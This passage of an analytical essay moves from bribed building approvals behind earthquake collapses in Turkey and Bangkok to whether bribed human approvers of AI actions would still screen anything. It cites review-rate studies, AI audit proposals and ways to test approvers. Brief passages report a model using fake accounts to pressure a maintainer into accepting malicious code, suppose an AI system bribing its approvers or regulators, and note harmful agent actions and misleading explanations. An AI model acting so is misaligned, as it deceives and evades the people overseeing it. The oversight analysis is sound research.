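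The engineer who had tested the soil at the Gözde Apartmanı in Gaziantep province, where 25 people died, was on trial. His August 2000 report had warned of shallow groundwater and a risk that the soil would behave like liquid in an earthquake, and it recommended deep foundations. Construction had started in 1998, two years before the municipality received the report. In August 2023 the district governor allowed an investigation of the municipality's technical affairs manager, but by late 2024 lawyers on the case had seen no progress. The governor's office said it could identify only two officials who had signed the building permit, one of whom was dead.

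The New Arab found only one mayor on trial, Ökkeş Kavak of Nurdağı, and he was being tried as a contractor. His construction company had worked on projects with another builder who sat on the local council. A mayor with a construction business has a conflict of interest if his municipality issues its permits. But a trial about his work as a builder can end without establishing how any permit was granted.

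Cases against officials that do reach court may depend on expert opinion. After two blocks of the Hamidiye Sitesi in Kahramanmaraş collapsed, killing 148 people, a court acquitted the officials involved. In November 2026 an appeals court overturned the acquittals because the trial court had not resolved contradictions between expert reports, according to Son Dakika's *Hamidiye Sitesi davasında istinaf bozma kararı verdi* (2026). The appeals court ordered a new report.

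The lack of bribery convictions is weak evidence that bribes were rare. Prosecutors have had trouble investigating officials at all, and they can win a negligence case without tracing any money. In the İsias case, any payment for the original permit would have been made 30 years before the hotel fell.

### Corruption and its rivals

The case for blaming corruption rests mainly on accounts from people in the building trade and on the way Turkish politics works. *Türkiye*, a review by the anticorruption research center U4, cites accounts collected by the campaign group Şeffaflık. These accounts describe informal ties between developers, engineers and municipal officials, and in some cases bribery and falsified documents, behind buildings that later collapsed. The review also cites observers who say construction companies were allowed to build unsafely in exchange for political and financial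 support.

These accounts make it likely that bribery produced some false approvals. They do not show how often this happened, because people who have something to report are not a random sample of builders. The political support they describe is also hard to classify, because a donation to a party may be a bribe if it buys a permit, but it may only win general goodwill.

Another possible explanation is that most of the buildings were old. In Hatay, most of those destroyed were built before the stricter rules that followed the 1999 earthquake. But an old building may also have had a bad permit, as the İsias Hotel did, so age and careless approval can both be causes. Officials also had warnings about existing buildings, including a survey of Antakya, reported in 2011, that found 12,000 to 13,000 at risk. Failing to strengthen or empty a dangerous building may be negligent, but it is different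 from approving a new one.

Buildings may also have collapsed because the shaking was stronger than they were required to withstand, especially where a low official risk rating at the time of the permit had set that requirement too low. The İsias court gave weight to both the strength of the shaking and the low rating. Lawyers in Gaziantep replied that officials could not blame the earthquake's strength alone, because official reports from 2021 had already identified faults in local construction. To test this explanation for a particular building, experts would need to compare the shaking at its site with the level required when it got its permit, much as Cao did for Sichuan.

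Local politics may affect earthquake damage in a way that has little to do with bribes. Karagul (2025), in *Short-Sighted Demands, Long-Term Consequences*, compared neighborhoods on either side of municipal boundaries, which would usually have felt similar shaking but had different local governments. Destruction was about 20% lower where the same party had governed for more than 25 years than in adjacent, politically contested neighborhoods.

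Karagul argues that competition for votes discourages politicians from enforcing the rules unless other institutions constrain them. An owner notices at once when the municipality orders an extra floor demolished, but the benefit may not appear until an earthquake decades later. This explanation fits the amnesties, which governments often introduced before elections. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that long rule by one party leads to corruption and therefore weaker buildings.

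The comparison depends on neighborhoods being alike except for who governed them. But a municipal boundary may follow a river or the edge of an old town, where the soil or the age of the housing also changes. Karagul also measured destruction, not permits or bribes, so the results don't show whether a long-governed municipality had stricter inspectors, fewer bribes or neither.

Bozçağa, a political scientist at King's College London, proposes almost the opposite hypothesis in *Regulatory Failures in Disaster-Prone Areas*. She suggests that a long-serving mayor can undermine the independence of the officials who enforce building rules. She proposes to test this by using building permits and close elections to compare mayors who served several terms with those who served only one. Both hypotheses could be right, because a party can hold a municipality for decades while changing its mayor.

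### The audit office tower in Bangkok

The Bangkok tower was to house Thailand's State Audit Office. It was the only building in Thailand to collapse completely in the earthquake, which was centered in neighboring Myanmar. ABC News' *A Chinese executive is convicted* (2026) puts the death toll at 92 or more, while the broadcaster Thai PBS (2026) gives 95. Shaking alone is unlikely to explain the collapse, because so many other buildings survived, though an unfinished tower may be more vulnerable than a finished one.

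The government announced its engineering findings in June 2025, and four engineering institutions took part in the inspection. The Nation Thailand's *SAO releases one-year report on building collapse, cites four main causes* (2026) sets them out:

- The collapse began on the first four floors, where the shear walls failed. These are the concrete walls that help a tall building resist sideways forces.
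- Concrete samples from the shear walls were, on average, below the required standard.
- The construction drawings did not comply with the law, so the building could withstand less force than the law required.
- Where beams joined the shear walls, the steel bars did not extend far enough into the concrete, which weakened the connections.

Weak concrete is hard to detect without taking samples, but an engineer can check a drawing against the law at any time. In Delhi, officials enforced the rules that a superior could easily verify from the file. Easy verification protects people only if someone competent does the checking, however. The Bangkok drawings were also on file, yet they were used despite breaking the law.

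Prosecutors have charged 23 people and companies involved in designing, supervising and building the tower. The defendants include Italian-Thai Development and China Railway No. 10, the partners in the joint venture that was building it. The charges include professional failures that caused deaths, and jointly forging documents and using them. The Thaiger's *Auditor General building collapse leads to 23 fraud indictments* also lists breaches of building control and procurement laws.

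Forgery and bribery can produce the same false approval but involve different people. An engineer whose signature is forged has not sold an approval. The official who accepts the forged document may be honest, careless or bribed. The reported charges against the 23 defendants do not include bribing an official.

All 23 defendants deny the charges and dispute the concrete tests. The Thai news site Post Today (2026) reports that the two construction companies applied in June 2026 to have the concrete tested again in Switzerland. The court had already refused one such request. This time the companies wanted the court to watch them collect the samples, but prosecutors and some of the other defendants objected. A foreign laboratory might have no stake in the retest, but whoever chose the samples could still bias the result.

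The court was still hearing prosecution witnesses in late November 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission is separately investigating whether state officials were involved. According to the newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026), the audit office's spokesman said on November 27 that the commission had asked for more documents and explanations but had not notified the office of charges against any of its staff on the ten committees connected with the project.

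In the only convictions so far, a court found on November 18 that China Railway No. 10's Thai affiliate had used Thai shareholders to hide its foreign ownership. It sentenced the affiliate's director to three years in prison and convicted three of the shareholders. Investigators have also alleged bid-rigging. Hidden ownership and rigged bids may help explain how a company won the contract, but neither would show that anyone paid for approval of the drawings or the concrete.

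### What proof of a bribed approval looks like

No court is known to have found that an inspector or permit official took a bribe over a building that collapsed in an earthquake. A local court may have done so without attracting much attention, and some of the Turkish and Thai cases could still lead to such a finding. For now, the clearest example of a proven bribe behind the approval of a building that collapsed did not involve an earthquake.

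On June 29, 1995, the Sampoong department store in Seoul collapsed, killing 502 people. Its owners had changed the design during construction to turn the building into a department store, and had added a fifth floor. Investigators also found that the columns were thinner than the design required, and they blamed heavy air conditioning equipment on the roof. The building failed under its own weight and contents, so an earthquake could not explain the collapse.

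South Korean courts convicted the store's chairman over the deaths. They also convicted local district officials of taking bribes in connection with approvals for the building, which those officials had the power to refuse. The İsias judgment lists officials and the permits they handled, but no payment. In Bangkok, prosecutors have engineering evidence and allege forgery, but have not charged any official with selling an approval.

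Explaining why the store collapsed required engineering evidence beyond the bribery convictions. That evidence showed that several mistakes had combined, including some made after the building opened. An honest district official could have refused the design changes, but might never have learned about the thinner columns.

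## Would paid-off human approvers of AI actions screen anything?

Many people now approve the actions of AI systems. There appears to be no published field study of what happens when somebody bribes them. Even research on honest oversight is thin. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of it discusses oversight in the abstract or tests people on artificial tasks. Any answer therefore has to combine evidence about honest reviewers of AI work with evidence about bought approvals of people, cars, factories and buildings.

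### Who approves AI actions, and who could pay them

The best-documented examples come from software. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as writing a program and running commands on the programmer's computer. In the manual mode of Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, the user must approve individual commands and sometimes a plan for the whole job.

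According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans since August 14, 2026 have used an automated check instead of asking the user, unless the user had chosen another setting. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

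The maintainer of a shared software project is also an approver, deciding whether to accept code from people or AI agents. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described how a model had used fake accounts, rather than payment, to pressure a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer noticed and refused, according to an earlier institute statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

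Outside auditors assess some of the most capable models, occasionally before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter audits, notes that developers take part voluntarily, so they can usually release a model without an auditor's consent.

The firm that runs an AI system is the most likely to pay the approver, because it often already employs them. A salary is lawful, but it creates a conflict of interest if the firm wants quick approvals. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar arrangement at Boeing, where employees certified aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The surveys are evidence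 of pressure on the approvers, but they do not show which approvals were false.

The money might also come from an outsider, such as a contractor whose invoice an AI system has prepared for payment. This would be an ordinary bribe, like the favors the Massachusetts water company gave to get its drivers licensed.

An AI system that controls money could, in principle, pay the person who approves its actions. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify a claim that an AI system is safe, considers whether AI systems could bribe the regulators who evaluate them. It argues that most people would be hard to bribe because they could lose their lives or basic freedoms if they helped AI systems take control. But that argument applies only to extreme requests. Someone who lets through a single payment or software change risks being fired or prosecuted. Sergeant Cederquist in Massachusetts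 accepted bottled water and a driveway despite that kind of risk.

### How often honest reviewers catch a bad action

Human approvers may screen routine commands very little even when nobody pays them to approve, so a payoff may have little screening to remove. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers were paid to take part, not to approve anything, yet only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

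Ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If the testers approved harmless commands at that rate, the ratio of the two approval rates, p1/p2, was 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. After 50 prompts, the ratio was about 1.02, which is barely better than a lottery.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual review with its own automated check. But a university experiment that did not test Anthropic's check also found weak screening.

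Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The programmers had been warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, yet they fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

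Skill and time seem to have helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

The table shows how much screening a payment could remove. The last column assumes that reviewers approved every good item, so the true ratios may be lower.

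| Reviewer | Bad items stopped | Highest possible p1/p2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 1.05 |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 14% | 1.16 |
| Programmers checking for hidden defects | 39% | 1.65 |
| Advanced programmers checking for hidden defects | 57% | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's automated check, on the testers' commands | 89% | 9.1 |

An approver paid off to approve everything would have a ratio of 1. If they were paid off this way, Anthropic's testers would approve 14 more of every 100 dangerous commands, and the advanced programmers would approve 57 more of every 100 defects.

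In Anthropic's experiment, requiring human approval in addition to the automated check would have added almost no protection. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so paying off the human would have lowered it by about half a percentage point. People might add more where a decision depends on information the check doesn't have, such as whether a client asked for a transfer.

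In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) attribute weak review partly to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to the requests they approve. They also cite automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Giving reviewers more to read may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check records of an AI agent's steps and found that users' own criteria for a correct result could change.

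However, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a plan than to a command that comes after dozens of others.

A bribe therefore does the most damage where honest review works well. Buyers also have the most reason to pay there, as the owners of Mexico City's dirtiest cars did. So a careful software maintainer or an outside auditor is a more plausible target for a bribe than someone who already approves nearly every prompt.

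### Why a payment might remove all the screening

Delhi's officials sold exemptions from the road test more readily than exemptions from paperwork, probably because their superiors could check the paperwork. Many faults in AI work are also hard for a supervisor to detect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the code with hidden defects passed the automatic tests, so a supervisor who looked only at the test results would have approved it too.

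Even if the fault comes to light, a bribed approver can claim to have made an honest mistake if honest reviewers often make the same one. Suppose that one approver in 100 has taken money to approve everything, and the rest, like Anthropic's testers, let 86% of dangerous commands through. After an approver lets one through, the chance that this person took money rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. If honest reviewers stopped 89% of such commands, it would rise to about 8%. Courts trying officials over collapsed buildings face a similar difficulty.

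The price of an approval may not screen requests either. In Delhi, licensing agents asked only about 5% more to help a man who could not drive. A regular payment for approving whatever an AI system proposes would be the same for safe and dangerous requests. To charge more for dangerous requests, the approver would have to read closely enough to recognize them, and most of Anthropic's testers either did not notice the danger or did not act on it.

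An approver who does not bear the damage also has less reason to refuse. In Sichuan, patronage ties seem to have weakened schools and hospitals but not the officials' own headquarters. Someone who approves an AI system's decisions about other people's loans or medical care is in a similar position to the officials who oversaw the schools.

But bearing the risk does not guarantee careful review. Claude Code's users often approve commands that run on their own computers. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the AI agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use and the flagged sessions were not a random sample, so the difference may not be entirely due to the type of review. Still, these figures are no evidence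 that having something to lose made users reliable reviewers.

### What a paid approver might still refuse

Delhi's licensing agents often turned away applicants without the right papers. A paid-off approver of AI actions might likewise refuse a payment above a fixed limit or a transfer to an account outside the permitted list, because anyone who checked the record could see the violation. That would preserve some screening, but only for written rules that somebody checks. Having a record would not be enough, since the Bangkok tower's unlawful drawings were also on file.

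If the system keeps a full record of an AI action, a second reviewer can examine exactly the same code and request as the first, whereas a driver or a car may have changed between tests. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that the records can be too long and fast-moving to review properly, and that an AI agent's explanation of its actions may be misleading. A retest should therefore examine the action itself, not just the explanation.

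A price might also deter requests of little value. Suppose an approver charges $100. Nobody would pay that to get a harmless script approved if it saves only $20 of work, but a buyer would pay it for a risky change worth $5,000. The price selects for value to the buyer, which may have nothing to do with safety. Bribes picked good health supervisors in Weaver's study because the better candidates could and would pay more, but there is no obvious reason why the safest AI actions would be the most profitable. Buyers also do not have to outbid one another, because approvals of AI actions are not scarce. If an AI system is spending its operator's money, the price may deter even less.

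Retests offer a stronger reason to expect some screening. In Gujarat, false reports fell by about four-fifths under a system that combined retests with random assignment and independent pay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a related check for human approvers of AI actions, in which a firm mixes synthetic failures and known bad outputs into real requests and counts how many the approvers catch. If the firm also planted good requests, it could directly measure the approval rates for good and bad requests, which the Delhi and Gujarat studies could only approximate.

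The number of planted requests needed depends on how often honest reviewers catch them. At the 14% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a firm would need 21 dangerous commands to bring an honest reviewer's chance of approving them all below the usual 5% threshold. At the 5% rate seen late in long sessions it would need 59, and at the 39% rate of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers only six. These figures assume that every planted fault is equally hard to spot. Even then, the method would wrongly flag up to one honest reviewer in 20, so a failed test would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a bribe.

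Planted requests can also fail to catch an approver who sells only certain approvals. The Massachusetts troopers gave false passes to favored applicants, but more than half of all applicants still failed. Gujarat's retesters avoided this problem by repeating a sample of the auditors' real readings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise recommends using past cases, with experts given enough time and resources to establish the right answer.

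The same framework suggests letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are novel, high-impact or hard to undo. With fewer requests to read, approvers would have less excuse for missing a bad one. But each remaining approval would matter more, so a buyer might offer more for it.

### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

Outside auditors of AI developers have much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AI companies and philanthropy fund most of their work, and auditors may fear losing access to future models if they publish unwelcome findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Pymetrics, which sells AI hiring tools, helped frame the questions its auditors asked, and that HireVue, another seller, controlled the scope of its audit and how the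 results reached the public.

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work. As evidence, they cite a two-year randomized trial of environmental audits whose description matches the Gujarat experiment, and they attribute its more accurate audits to payment from a common pool. But the trial combined that payment with random assignment of auditors and retests, as J-PAL explains, so it is much weaker evidence for a central fund alone.

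*Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Gujarat trial as one of the few studies of alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. It lists possible sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so an auditor paid by an insurer would have a client that bears some of the damage. The proposal does not recommend a particular model but calls for progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026.

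The proposal also sets out four levels of assurance. Only the third and fourth require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, and it calls the third at least "very difficult" to achieve today. For the most capable AI, it recommends at least the first level, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. An audit at this level might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The proposal says that payment should never depend on the result, but a company could still choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

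Other proposals focus on who selects the auditors. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests that auditors the developer did not choose should get access to a model before its full release. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers private auditors appointed by public bodies. According to the paper, this should reduce conflicts of interest, but the extra bureaucracy could cause delays, and private auditors may see less evidence than a public authority would. An auditor that sold other services to the company it audits could still have a conflict of interest.

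A developer could still limit what auditors see, even if they were randomly assigned and independently paid. Gujarat's auditors could sample a plant's chimney and wastewater, but outside auditors of AI models often get only a few weeks and can do little more than send a model questions and read its answers. An honest auditor with so little access may miss the same faults as a bribed one.

AI audits would also be harder to check by retesting because the standard is less clear. Duflo and colleagues could identify false reports in Gujarat because the law set numerical limits and someone else could repeat the measurement. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet for auditing the most capable AI systems. It recommends that auditors document their methods well enough for another auditor to reproduce the results. Until auditors agree on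 what a model must do to pass, a second auditor could repeat every test and still not know whether the first approval was false.
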